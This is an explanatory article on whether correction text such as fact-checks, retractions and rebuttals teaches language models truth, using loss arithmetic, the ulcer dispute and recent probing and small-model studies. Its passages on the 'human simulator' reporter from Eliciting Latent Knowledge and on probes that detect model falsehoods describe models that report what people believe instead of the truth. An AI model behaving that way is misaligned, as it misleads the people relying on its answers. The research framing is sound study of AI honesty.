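# Corrections, rebuttals and settled disputes as a training signal for truth in language models

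## What correction text is and why it might teach a model the truth

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, and a good deal of that writing is wrong, including old textbooks, rumours, advertising and honest mistakes. The collection also contains correction text, which is text in which somebody declares an earlier claim wrong. For example, a fact-checker rates a politician's figure as false, a journal withdraws an article, or a historian tells how a scientific quarrel ended. The verdict is the part that gives the judgement, and it can be one word or a whole paragraph.

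Ordinary training treats these passages as more text to predict, and nobody flags them as more trustworthy than the rest. But unlike other text, they show which of two conflicting claims prevailed. A model that learns to predict these verdicts might learn to judge claims in the process. It might also learn something much simpler, which is what sort of claim people tend to contradict.

### Predicting the next token

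Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A predictor is a model trained to assign high probability to the next token. At each position in a passage, from left to right, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the author wrote. A probability of 0.99 gives a penalty of about 0.01 bits, one half gives 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits and 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits. The average penalty over all positions is the cross-entropy loss.

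Suppose a passage opens "The claim that stress causes most stomach ulcers is", and the next token is either "false" or "true". If 95% of the training passages with this opening continue with "false", a predictor minimizes its average loss by giving "false" a probability of 0.95. Its average loss is then 0.29 bits, compared with 0.42 bits at a probability of 0.80 and 0.35 bits at 0.99. This calculation depends only on what authors wrote, not on what causes stomach ulcers.

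Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases slightly. Each training step shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When researchers say that a loss "gives a gradient toward" some ability, they mean that small changes toward that ability lower the loss. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is proportional to the token's predicted probability minus 1 if the author wrote that token, and to the predicted probability alone if not. In the ulcer example, the upward and downward pushes on the score for "false" cancel when its predicted probability is exactly 0.95, so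 the prediction settles there.

If two internal procedures yield the same probabilities on every training passage, they have the same loss, so the loss does not favor either one.

### Who gives the verdict, and when

Correction text comes in several kinds, which differ in who judges the claim and whether the verdict appears before or after it.

In a fact-check, an outsider judges the claim, usually a journalist at a news outlet or a specialised organisation. The body of the article quotes the claim, rates it, and then lays out the evidence, though the headline often states the rating first.

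Journal editors issue retractions, sometimes at the authors' own request, while errata come mostly from the authors. Both appear after the article, often years later. In the text, however, a retraction can come first, because publishers commonly put the word "Retracted" before the title. Older copies of the article still circulate unmarked. Official bodies also add notices to their own documents. An archived copy of the National Institutes of Health's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), a statement by a panel that the American medical research agency convened, has a later notice at the top warning that the text is more than five years old and that some of it may be "at worst simply wrong". The notice covers the whole document without identifying specific claims.

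In an open argument, an opponent of the claim writes the rebuttal. The rebuttal first quotes or paraphrases the claim, then gives a verdict on it. The writer is a party to the dispute, the other side may well reply, and the rebuttal itself may be wrong.

Historians, textbook authors, expert panels and prize committees write retrospective accounts of settled disputes with the later evidence in hand, and they tend to open with the outcome. The first sentence of the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005) on that year's prize in medicine names the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and its role in ulcers. Some paragraphs later, the release states that in 1982 doctors blamed stress and lifestyle, and then repeats the outcome after that claim, describing it as "now firmly established".

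The order of claim and verdict matters because a language model predicts text from left to right. When the claim comes first, the model has to predict the verdict from the claim and whatever it has learned elsewhere, so any ability to judge claims improves its prediction of the verdict. When the verdict comes first, the model has to predict what sort of statement follows a phrase like "it is a myth that", and the same ability slightly improves its predictions across the wording of the claim. By the rules of probability, a perfect predictor could save the same total number of bits in either order. Experiments are needed to show whether a real network learns the same thing from both.

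### Two hypotheses and a stomach bacterium

The hopeful hypothesis is that a model learns to track truth by predicting enough correction text, so that its predictions depend on whether a claim is true and not only on how people usually judge similar claims. Corrections cover millions of claims, most of them false, and a working knowledge of physiology or public finance is an efficient way to predict many of the verdicts.

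The deflationary hypothesis is that the model learns the contradiction pattern, meaning the features of a claim (its wording, topic and source) that predict whether other text will contradict it. A model needs no knowledge of medicine to predict that a promised miracle cure will be debunked. The notice on the 1994 ulcer statement is an extreme case. The stated reason for it is the statement's age, so a model could predict it from the date alone, even though the statement's central advice, antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, has held up.

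The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart because they usually predict the same text, and the ulcer dispute shows why. The philosopher of science Thagard (1997) traces the dispute in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach biopsy, when doctors widely believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there for long. Barry Marshall, then training in internal medicine, joined him in 1981 and designed a study of 100 patients. By October 1982 Marshall had found that only people with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, carried the bacteria, and that all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had them. In January 1983 he submitted a report to the Australian gastroenterologists' meeting, but the organisers rejected it while accepting 59 of the 67 submissions. *The Lancet* published the study in 1984, but many specialists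 thought it preposterous that bacteria could cause ulcers. Marshall recalls in Upworthy Science's *He Poisoned Himself to Find a Cure for Stomach Ulcers* that to them it was "like saying the Earth is flat".

Opinion then changed, slowly and with reservations. The National Institutes of Health held its consensus conference in February 1994. *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (Yamada, Searle and colleagues, 1994) presented the panel's findings that July, including its advice to give infected ulcer patients antimicrobial drugs as well as acid-reducing drugs. In 1997, Thagard still called the bacterial theory somewhat controversial. The Nobel Assembly awarded Marshall and Warren the prize on 3 October 2005.

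A predictor that tracks truth and one that uses only the contradiction pattern can assign identical probabilities on texts from this record. When a specialist's article from 1985 introduces the bacterial theory of ulcers and is about to judge it, the pattern predictor expects a dismissal. The truth-tracking predictor must do the same to get a low loss, because the loss depends on what the specialist wrote in 1985, not on whether the theory is true. When a health column from 2010 brings up the stress theory, both predictors expect the word "myth".

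They come apart only where the verdict follows the facts and the pattern points the other way. Suppose a model with a training cutoff in 1985, so that it has seen no text from after that year, and ask it to predict how an article from 2005 will describe the cause of ulcers. By every surface feature the bacterial theory looks like a loser: a trainee's idea, at odds with the textbooks, refused by a conference that took nearly everything else. In its favour stand the biopsies. A predictor that could weigh them would give the theory better odds than its reputation warranted. A later-resolved dispute, one that was open at the training cutoff and has been settled since, is for this reason a much sharper test than any quantity of text about disputes already closed. (How many bits knowledge of the truth can save beyond the pattern has an exact formula, a conditional mutual information.)

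The evidence made a bacterial cause more likely, but not certain. Finding the bacteria in thirteen out of thirteen patients showed a correlation, but the bacteria might have been settling in tissue that was already damaged, and Marshall and Warren themselves wrote only that the organism "may be an important factor". Even after the dispute was settled, the bacterium was not blamed for every ulcer. The Nobel Assembly attributes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to it, while Thagard gives 35% as the share of gastric ulcers caused by anti-inflammatory drugs such as aspirin. The two figures for gastric ulcers cannot both be right unless some cases have two causes. A model that learns from real verdicts learns from judgements that are graded and slightly inconsistent, like these.

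### Where the question came from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known statement of the suspicion that a model might learn people's judgements instead of the facts. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. It imagines an AI system that operates a vault protecting a diamond and chooses its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show. Some plans end with a thief tampering with the camera, so that the picture looks fine even though the diamond is gone. In some sense the predictor has this information, since it had to account for the tampering to predict the picture. The designers therefore add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

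Two very different reporters fit that training. The "direct translator" answers from the predictor's own model of events. The "human simulator" answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video. As long as the human labels are right, both give the same answers, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason for training to find one rather than the other. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator gets a lower loss because it copies them.

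In correction text, the author of the verdict takes the labeller's place. A model predicts 1985 journals better by simulating what gastroenterologists believed then than by reporting what is true of stomachs. Retrospective accounts help because they replace the specialist of 1985 with the specialist of 2005, and a model that faithfully simulates the later specialist gets ulcers right. But it is still simulating a specialist, so it will be wrong wherever the specialists of 2005 were wrong.

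Christiano and colleagues show that a reporter can have a low loss while merely imitating human judgement, but they do not estimate how often this happens. They look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. They do not claim that real training usually produces the simulator. They even find it plausible at first sight that training would naturally produce an honest reporter, since the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene.

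In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) accepted that a model trained to imitate people may repeat common misconceptions. They doubted that larger models alone would fix this, because the problem lies in the training objective. But truth is a useful feature for many predictions, so they thought a model might represent it internally even when its output is false. They tried to find that representation without using labels that marked which answers were correct.

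Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with each answer. It records the model's internal activations for both versions, then subtracts the average "yes" activations from the "yes" version and the average "no" activations from the "no" version, so that the probe can't simply rely on which answer was written. Then it fits the probe, a small function that turns activations into a probability that the answer is true. The probe's loss has two terms. The first is [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]², which is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is the square of the smaller probability, which penalizes answering 0.5 to everything.

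The probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models of that period (excluding a sixth that had trained on most of the test material). The models' own outputs were correct 67.2% of the time after an adjustment for bias toward one answer. A probe fitted with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the unsupervised one closed about a quarter of the gap. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on the same model stayed above 80%. This could mean that the model kept the knowledge while giving false outputs, but the prefix may have lowered accuracy merely by being unusual, since a footnote reports much the same behaviour when the preceding answers were correct.

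The result is only suggestive about the effect of corrections. The probe's two conditions fit any set of judgements that is confident and consistent, including widely held opinion. For example, a doctor who in 1982 affirmed that stress causes ulcers would also have denied that it does not. The datasets, which range from film reviews to common-sense reasoning, were not built to contrast accepted opinion with fact. Burns and colleagues also did not vary how much correction text their models were trained on, so the 71.2% does not show whether corrections contributed to what the probe found.

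## What the training loss rewards when a text says a claim is wrong

A predictor that uses the truth of a claim can usually predict a text's verdict on it a little better than one that uses only the kind of claim people contradict. Information theory sets an upper limit on this improvement, which is the most a model could lower its training loss by switching from the contradiction pattern to the truth.

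### The most that truth can save

Let V be the verdict, T the truth of the claim, and F the claim's visible features (the wording, topic and source that make up the contradiction pattern). For simplicity, V and T are each either "true" or "false".

A predictor that sees only a claim's features can't distinguish between claims with the same features. If fact-checkers judged 95% of the claims in one such group false, the lowest possible average penalty for that group is 0.29 bits, as in the stress ulcer example. The average of these minimum penalties over all groups, weighted by group size, is the conditional entropy H(V|F).

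Now tell the predictor which claims are true. It can divide each group into true and false claims and use a different probability for each part. The minimum average penalty is then H(V|F,T). This can't exceed H(V|F), because the predictor could always ignore the division and keep the old probability for both parts. The difference is the most that knowing the truth can save per verdict, beyond the contradiction pattern:

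I(V;T|F) = H(V|F) − H(V|F,T)

This is the conditional mutual information between V and T given F. It is zero if checkers reject true and false claims with the same features equally often. It is also zero if the features already determine whether a claim is true, so that claims with the same features are either all true or all false.

### A worked example

This example uses assumed rates. Suppose checkers judge 90% of the claims they examine false. A predictor that uses only this base rate has an average loss of 0.469 bits per verdict. If a claim's visible features let it predict each verdict with a calibrated confidence of 95%, the average loss drops to 0.286 bits. Now suppose the predictor is told whether each claim is true, and verdicts match the truth 98% of the time whatever the claim looks like. The average loss is then 0.141 bits, which is 0.145 bits lower than with the visible features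 alone.

If the article has 600 tokens and an average loss of 2 bits per token, this saving is about 0.012% of the 1,200-bit total. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard training objective as a plain sum over every token of every document. A bit saved on the word "false" therefore counts the same as a bit saved on a comma, and the verdict gets no extra weight for being the point of the article.

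In this example, knowing the features saves 0.183 bits over the base rate, more than also knowing the truth then saves. The features are probably also easier to learn, since a model can pick up the typical wording of miracle-cure claims without knowing any medicine.

Moreover, only a model with perfect knowledge would save 0.145 bits. If a model's own judgement of truth is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the claim's features, it saves only 0.048 bits, a third of the maximum, even when it combines this judgement with the features as well as possible. The saving is small because most checked claims that look like myths are false. When this model judges one of them true, the claim is still false about three times out of four, so the judgement can shift the prediction only a little.

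A small average reduction in loss can still come from strong pushes on a few tokens. When a predictor gives "true" a probability of 0.05 and the checker writes "true", the push on the score for "true" is 19 times as strong as when the checker writes the expected "false". But over a group of similar-looking claims these pushes cancel, as they did in the ulcer example, unless the network already contains a signal that varies with the truth of the claims. Training can then strengthen the connection between that signal and the verdict. A network that has learned some physiology from other text has such a signal for medical claims, but the verdicts alone will give little help to a network that hasn't.

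### Four kinds of claim

The assumptions above also determine the number of checked claims of each kind. The table shows these numbers per 10,000 claims, rounded, with the verdict that each predictor makes more likely.

| Claim | Number | Contradiction pattern only | Tracking truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, looks like a myth | 9,149 | "false" | "false" |
| True, looks like a myth | 295 | "false" | "true" |
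| False, does not look like a myth | 17 | "true" | "false" |
| True, does not look like a myth | 538 | "true" | "true" |

The two predictors favour the same verdict when appearance and truth agree, differing only in confidence (95% against 98%), but favour opposite verdicts when appearance and truth conflict. These mismatched claims make up about 3% of the total but account for 88% of the 0.145 bits. A model that relied on appearance alone would judge 97% of the claims in the table correctly. A high score on an ordinary collection of fact-checked claims is therefore almost no evidence that a model tracks truth, and a useful test has to consist mostly of the two mismatched kinds.

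The same problem affects attempts to read truth from a model's internal activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work that were designed to detect falsehoods. The test used 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character prompt. The paper concludes that researchers need training data in which truth is not correlated with confounding concepts.

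In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from claims that sound false but are true, or sound true but are false. The prompt first shows the model claims whose truth is obvious, each with its answer, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). A model could get these answers either by saying what is true or by saying what sounds true. The model then has to judge 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The researchers ran the test on copies of two open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus, that their developers had saved at many points during training.

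The models switched suddenly between answering by truth and answering by plausibility, even late in training, while the training loss looked stable. On an arithmetic test in the same study, whose worked examples happened to have the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the larger OLMo 3 model went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 81.7% within 40 billion tokens of training, out of more than 2 trillion. Wen and colleagues think general and shallow methods compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which the model uses. This would make sense if answering by truth and answering by plausibility differ in loss by only a few hundredths of a percent, since training would then do little to keep the model answering either way.

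The test is not quite a test of the contradiction pattern, though. Common misconceptions sound plausible, but websites often debunk them, so a model that had learned only which claims people contradict could get the frogs right. The half made up of surprising truths is harder for such a model. But the two sample answers that Wen and colleagues print for that half are both "false", and if the rest are too, a model that repeated the previous answer would also fail.

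### Which claims checkers choose

Fact-checkers look for claims that are prominent and doubtful. In the table, 11 of every 12 checked claims are false. If only 1 in 20 of the claims in circulation were false, checkers would have to be about 200 times as likely to pick any given false claim as any given true one to produce that proportion. A model trained on their articles correctly learns that a claim quoted in a fact-check is probably false, but it would be badly wrong if it applied this to ordinary sentences.

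Because checkers choose claims by how they sound, they are also more likely to check a true claim that sounds absurd than a false one that sounds dull. This is why the table has 295 of the first kind and only 17 of the second. A model therefore gets some practice at accepting odd truths but almost none at rejecting plausible falsehoods, and accepting a plausible falsehood is arguably the more dangerous mistake.

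Retractions are a more extreme case. A retraction notice always withdraws the article, and journals don't publish notices saying that an article has not been retracted. Once a model recognises a retraction notice, it can predict the verdict, and knowing the truth doesn't lower the loss on the verdict any further. The model still has to predict which article the notice names, and an ability to recognise unsound research would help slightly with that.

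This suggests that which claims are checked matters more than how many. If 20% of checked claims were mismatched instead of 3%, and verdicts still matched the truth 98% of the time, the saving per verdict would quadruple to 0.60 bits. Someone who wanted corrections to teach truth could therefore add verdicts on unremarkable claims, including many that turn out to be false.

### When the verdict is wrong

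The loss compares the prediction with what the checker wrote, so when the checker is wrong, it rewards predicting the wrong verdict. If a model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.98 and the checker writes the wrong one, the loss is 5.6 bits, and the training step lowers the probability the model gives to the correct verdict on similar claims.

The damage depends on the kind of mistake checkers make. If they err at random on 10% of the same 10,000 claims instead of 2%, the saving from truth falls from 0.145 to 0.075 bits, but the training loss still favours the truth. The damage is much worse if checkers judge claims by appearance, as many specialists did when they dismissed the bacterial theory of ulcers. If checkers always did this, their verdicts would depend only on the claims' visible features, and the saving from truth would be zero however many corrections the model read.

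Checkers could also be consistently wrong in a way unrelated to appearance. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts share prices successfully just by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. They use the story to warn that what a probe extracts from a model may not be what the model itself relies on, but the same reasoning applies to checkers' verdicts. If verdicts matched the truth 2% of the time instead of 98%, knowing the truth would leave exactly the same uncertainty about the verdict, and a predictor could lower its loss by working out the truth and giving the opposite answer. So the formula measures how useful the truth is for prediction, and a large saving does not mean that the predictions are true.

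A language model can use an article's date, vocabulary and citations to identify which period it comes from, and can learn a separate verdict on a claim for each period, so later corrections do not simply cancel earlier ones.

### When the verdict is already known

If the headline gives the rating, any predictor can copy it when the body of the article repeats it, so knowing the truth barely helps predict it there. The benefit that moves to the wording of the claim is spread over the claim's tokens. If 0.145 bits are divided equally among 20 tokens, each gets only about 0.007 bits.

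Memorization has a similar effect. Hundreds of articles give the same verdict on a popular myth, and a model that has memorized the verdict doesn't have to work out whether the myth is true. In the formula, the claim's exact wording is one of its visible features, and for a familiar claim the wording is enough to predict the verdict. Knowing whether a claim is true helps prediction mainly when the model hasn't seen the claim before, or has seen it too rarely to remember the verdict.

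But storing many verdicts takes a lot of capacity. Suppose a network had to record the verdicts on a million claims. An ideal code that used the visible features would need about 286,000 bits. If it also had a method for working out which claims are true, it would need 141,000 bits plus the description of the method. The method therefore saves space only if its description takes less than 145,000 bits, or about 18 kilobytes.

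Medicine, economics and history cannot fit into 18 kilobytes. But a language model also needs them to predict textbooks, company reports and clinical trials. If predicting that text already justifies storing the knowledge, the verdicts only need to justify the far fewer bits that connect it to the words "true" and "false". The calculation is rough, because real networks are not ideal codes and gradient descent does not search for the shortest description. It also favours truth only to the extent that truth is the simplest way to summarise the verdicts. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), small models showed no preference for correct answers over a coherent falsehood.

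### What truth predicts besides the verdict

The verdict is one word among hundreds, and the truth of a claim affects many of the other words. If a minister says that unemployment fell, the truth of the claim affects which figures the article quotes, what the experts say and what later articles report.

However, the answer to a yes-or-no question can't save more bits than there were bits of uncertainty about it. In the worked example, a predictor given a claim's features has only 0.20 bits of uncertainty about whether the claim is true. Adding the answer therefore saves at most 0.20 bits over the whole article, no matter how long it is, compared with 0.145 bits on the verdict alone.

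To reduce its loss by more, a predictor has to know the facts behind the verdict. Suppose an article is about to quote the unemployment rate, and a predictor that doesn't know the rate considers 16 figures equally likely. Knowing the rate would reduce the loss on that figure by 4 bits, almost 28 times the reduction on the verdict from knowing whether the claim is true. Such facts also affect text that no fact-checker wrote. Trial reports from the 1990s give the share of patients whose ulcers came back after antibiotics, and that share depended on what causes ulcers, regardless of what reviewers had thought in 1985. The evidence in and around corrections probably does the most to make a model accurate, and the verdict adds a little.

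Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a case in which knowing whether a claim is true reduces the training loss as much as it can. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In their artificial data, each example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can check the first pair and, if it is wrong, lower its confidence that the second attribute will be the correct one.

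If the model doesn't check whether the first pair is true, its best prediction always gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. A model that does check can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in correct examples and spread its probability evenly in random ones. When the number of possible attributes is very large, the difference in loss is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the value in the main experiment. Even at that value, a small network learned to separate true first pairs from false ones. It memorised the attributes within 1,000 training batches, and an internal signal for the distinction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

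So a saving smaller than 0.145 bits can be enough, though conditions were unusually favourable. Examples were only four tokens long, so the 0.08 bits were a much larger share of what the network could learn, and the model could tell a false pair from a true one only by checking it. There was also no contradiction pattern that the model could learn first to gain most of the saving. Ravfogel and colleagues also define truth as the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data. Their network learned to detect departures from what was usual in its training data, so on real text it would treat a common misconception as true.

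Denials cluster to some extent in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues studied 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of these events were marked as not having happened, and pairs of them appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. The labels reflect what each article presents as fact, so this is not quite the same as false claims clustering. Denials are what matter for correction text, though, and an article that rejects one claim is more likely to reject another.

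Exploiting such clustering can make a model less accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, sentences about which language a person speaks. The model assigned about 4.5 times less probability to the correct answer in the next sentence after two false sentences than after true ones. This is sensible for a predictor, because falsehoods often follow other falsehoods. A model can therefore distinguish true from false and use the distinction to predict more falsehoods.

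### Does prediction require a notion of truth?

Some critics doubt that a text predictor could track truth at all. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together without reference to meaning. In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model has no notion of truth, since it only models which words are likely to follow others.

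The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann think this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs accurate beliefs about companies to earn it. In the same way, they argue, distinguishing true statements from false ones may be a good way to predict the next token, even though the loss doesn't measure truth. They compare this with evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced animals that are right about many things.

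They point out that some situations put little pressure on people to hold accurate beliefs, and that in some evolutionary models a creature does better by misperceiving what it stands to gain, or by not forming beliefs at all. So they don't claim that prediction always requires truth, and they consider it largely an empirical question whether language models have beliefs. In the formula, the pressure from verdicts also depends on the situation. It is strong where claims are mismatched and checkers are accurate, and it vanishes where checkers judge by appearance.

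Their experiments show how easily a probe can track something other than truth. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, an earlier Meta model, using statements labelled true or false. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific statements they had not seen, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%. The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues did no better on pairs of statements and their negations, at 50% to 57%, mostly because its probes had learned to detect the negation.

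Levinstein and Herrmann explain that a probe learns to predict the label, and that many properties fit the labels as well as truth does, such as being true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or accepted by scientists. If some labels are wrong, "commonly believed" may even fit them better than "true". A language model predicting verdicts is in much the same position, because common belief is useful for nearly the same predictions as truth. The usefulness of truth therefore isn't enough to establish that a model uses it. LLaMA may still have had an internal representation of truth that the probes missed.

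Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, object on different grounds. They accept for the sake of argument that a language model represents the world, and they agree that an accurate representation will probably help it predict text. But they hold that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. By that standard, a model trained only on text has no beliefs, because training shapes its internal states solely according to how well they help fit the data. If an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world fits the text best, that picture is not defective. They argue that later training can change this, for instance if people reward the model for truthful answers.

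Much of this disagreement is about the word "belief". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) repeat that tracking truth can be a means even where it is not the goal. They would count an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output. Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this and still deny that a false representation is defective in a model trained only on text. Both sides allow that truth usually helps the model predict text, but a simpler, false picture can be an exception. Verdicts that follow reputation are one such case, since reputation is easier to learn than the facts and, in the worked example, is right about 97% of the claims.

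Uniformity may be the hardest of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to meet. A reader commenting on the forum version of their earlier paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, thought it tricky to identify anything like beliefs in a system that has to be capable of "wearing many masks", because features that seem to carry meaning might do so only under a certain prompt or style of prompt. A model needs this versatility to predict a rebuttal well, since it has to continue the quoted claim as its supporters would and then the verdict as its opponents would, often within the same paragraph.

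## Small models trained from scratch on true and false text

Released language models are trained on so much text that nobody can trace a given behaviour to particular passages. Training a small network from scratch on artificial text avoids this problem, because the researcher decides how many statements are false and how the false ones relate to each other. Krestnikov (2026) did this in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* to find out which of two conflicting answers training favours. Ravfogel and colleagues instead used four-token examples to show how a network can develop an internal signal for falsehood.

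### Every problem solved twice

Krestnikov's paper is a single-author preprint, and he has revised it a good deal since the first version of March 2026. In the latest version, he withdraws some early claims because they failed checks he added later.

The training text consists of step-by-step solutions to problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. In the main design, every problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text marks which is which. Because the text leaves each dispute unsettled, if the network comes to favour the correct solutions, the reason must lie in the solutions themselves.

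The errors are either random or coherent. A random error is a slip at an arbitrary step, such as a wrong sign. A coherent error follows one false rule that applies to every problem of its type. For example, the rule may be that a × b equals a × (b − 1), which gives 40 for 10 × 5. The stress theory of ulcers was closer to the coherent kind, because doctors who held it applied the same mistaken account to patient after patient.

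Krestnikov expected the difference between random errors and a coherent false rule to matter because of compression. The earlier estimate relied on the same idea, that a method for working out verdicts can take less room than a list of them. A network can store the correct method once and use it on thousands of problems. Random errors follow no method, so the network has to memorise them one by one. A coherent false rule takes about as little room to store as the correct one.

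### Counting all the wrong answers

The usual test gives the network a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem and records which one it assigns the higher probability. Pair accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the correct solution gets the higher probability. This figure is misleading when errors are random, because each problem then has many possible wrong solutions and only one correct one.

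Suppose a problem has eight possible wrong solutions, and a network has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It assigns a probability of 50% to the correct solution and 6.25% to each wrong one. Pair accuracy is 100% because the correct solution is more probable than any single wrong one, even though the network has no preference for correct solutions as a group. A network that assigned 20% to the correct solution and 10% to each wrong one would also score 100%, but it would write a wrong solution four times out of five.

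The latest version of the paper therefore lists the wrong solutions that the random errors could have produced for a problem and adds up their probabilities. The aggregate share is

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the listed wrong solutions]

Each problem appears once right and once wrong, so a network that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text has a share of 50%. Krestnikov measures the share on the training problems, where this baseline is exact. The share therefore shows how a network resolves contradictions in its training text, not how well it solves new problems.

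At 86 million parameters, the largest size in the main experiment, the aggregate share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with a coherent false rule. The random-error networks had a pair accuracy of 87.4%, which is 37 points above chance, while their aggregate share was 9 points above chance. Krestnikov also reports replicating the difference between the two conditions at 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, though these networks had read less than half of their training text.

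The preference persisted when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones. In a related test at the same size, Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and one, two or four random wrong ones. This test used a slightly looser list of wrong solutions.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from frequency alone | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
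| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

With four errors for every correct solution, the correct one received almost twice the share expected from its frequency, but it was still the less likely outcome. Part of its lead over the expected share came from differences in length. On problems where the solutions were equally long, the lead in the last row was 11 points instead of 16.

A coherent false rule did not have this disadvantage. When 80% of the solutions followed it, the smallest networks (3.5 million parameters) preferred the correct solution in only 9.6% of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong solution, so probability is not split among several. The networks followed the majority, and if most of a real collection repeats one coherent error, a model will not favour the few correct statements just because they are correct.

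### What the new measure does to the old claims

The March version reported a pair accuracy of 83.1% for the smallest networks with random errors, and 66.7% when nine solutions in ten were wrong. Krestnikov took this as a sign that networks could favor correct mathematics even when most of the solutions they trained on were wrong. He now says that such figures are not evidence of a preference for correct solutions. He claims a preference at 86 million parameters, on two versions of the mathematical text, but not at smaller sizes.

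Below that size the aggregate share is far under 50%. Subtracting the gaps Krestnikov reports from his pair accuracies gives roughly 12% at 3.5 million parameters, 22% at 12 million and 36% at 26 million. A network that can't quite solve a problem spreads its probability over everything that resembles a solution, and most of it goes to wrong solutions because there are so many of them. The low shares therefore don't mean that small networks prefer errors. Krestnikov describes this effect as a downward leak in the measure, and it may make the 59.0% too low as well.

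For ordinary prose, Krestnikov took Wikipedia paragraphs containing a single name of a nationality, place or event, and listed every replacement of the same type, 2,764 on average. He also trained networks on unaltered Wikipedia text. Their share should have been near 100%, but it was between 1.7% and 5.6%. Because of this leak, the experiment can't show whether networks favor truth over random factual errors in natural text, as they do over random slips in mathematics. With coherent substitutions, where one name consistently replaces another, there was again only one wrong paragraph to compare, and the networks preferred the original in 46% to 49% of cases. This agrees with the result for coherent mathematical rules.

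When they wrote out the solutions themselves, 86-million-parameter networks trained with random errors got 70.4% of factoring problems right, compared with 38.3% for those trained with a coherent false rule. On derivatives, the figures were 79.5% and 56.5%. Neither kind could do long arithmetic. Networks trained with random errors seem to learn the correct method better, even if the probabilities show only a small difference.

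### Does compression explain it?

A preference for correct solutions over random errors fits the compression hypothesis but also other explanations, so Krestnikov tried to vary how compressible the errors were.

In one experiment he gave each type of problem several false rules and drew one of them at random for each problem. Every rule is short, but the network can't tell from the problem which one will be used, so adding rules should put the false side at a greater disadvantage. In the March version, pair accuracy rose as expected, from 46.6% with one false rule to 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. But a network with no preference would also produce a jump between one rule and two. With one false rule, it would give the correct and the wrong solution a probability of 50% each. With two, it would still give the correct solution 50% but each wrong one only 25%, so the correct solution would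 be more probable in every pair. The latest version no longer presents this experiment as evidence for compression and lists it under negative controls.

The other negative control is an experiment on description length, the amount of information needed to state a set of rules. If compression causes the preference for correct solutions, that preference should get stronger as the false system takes longer to describe. Krestnikov does not count this experiment as evidence for compression either.

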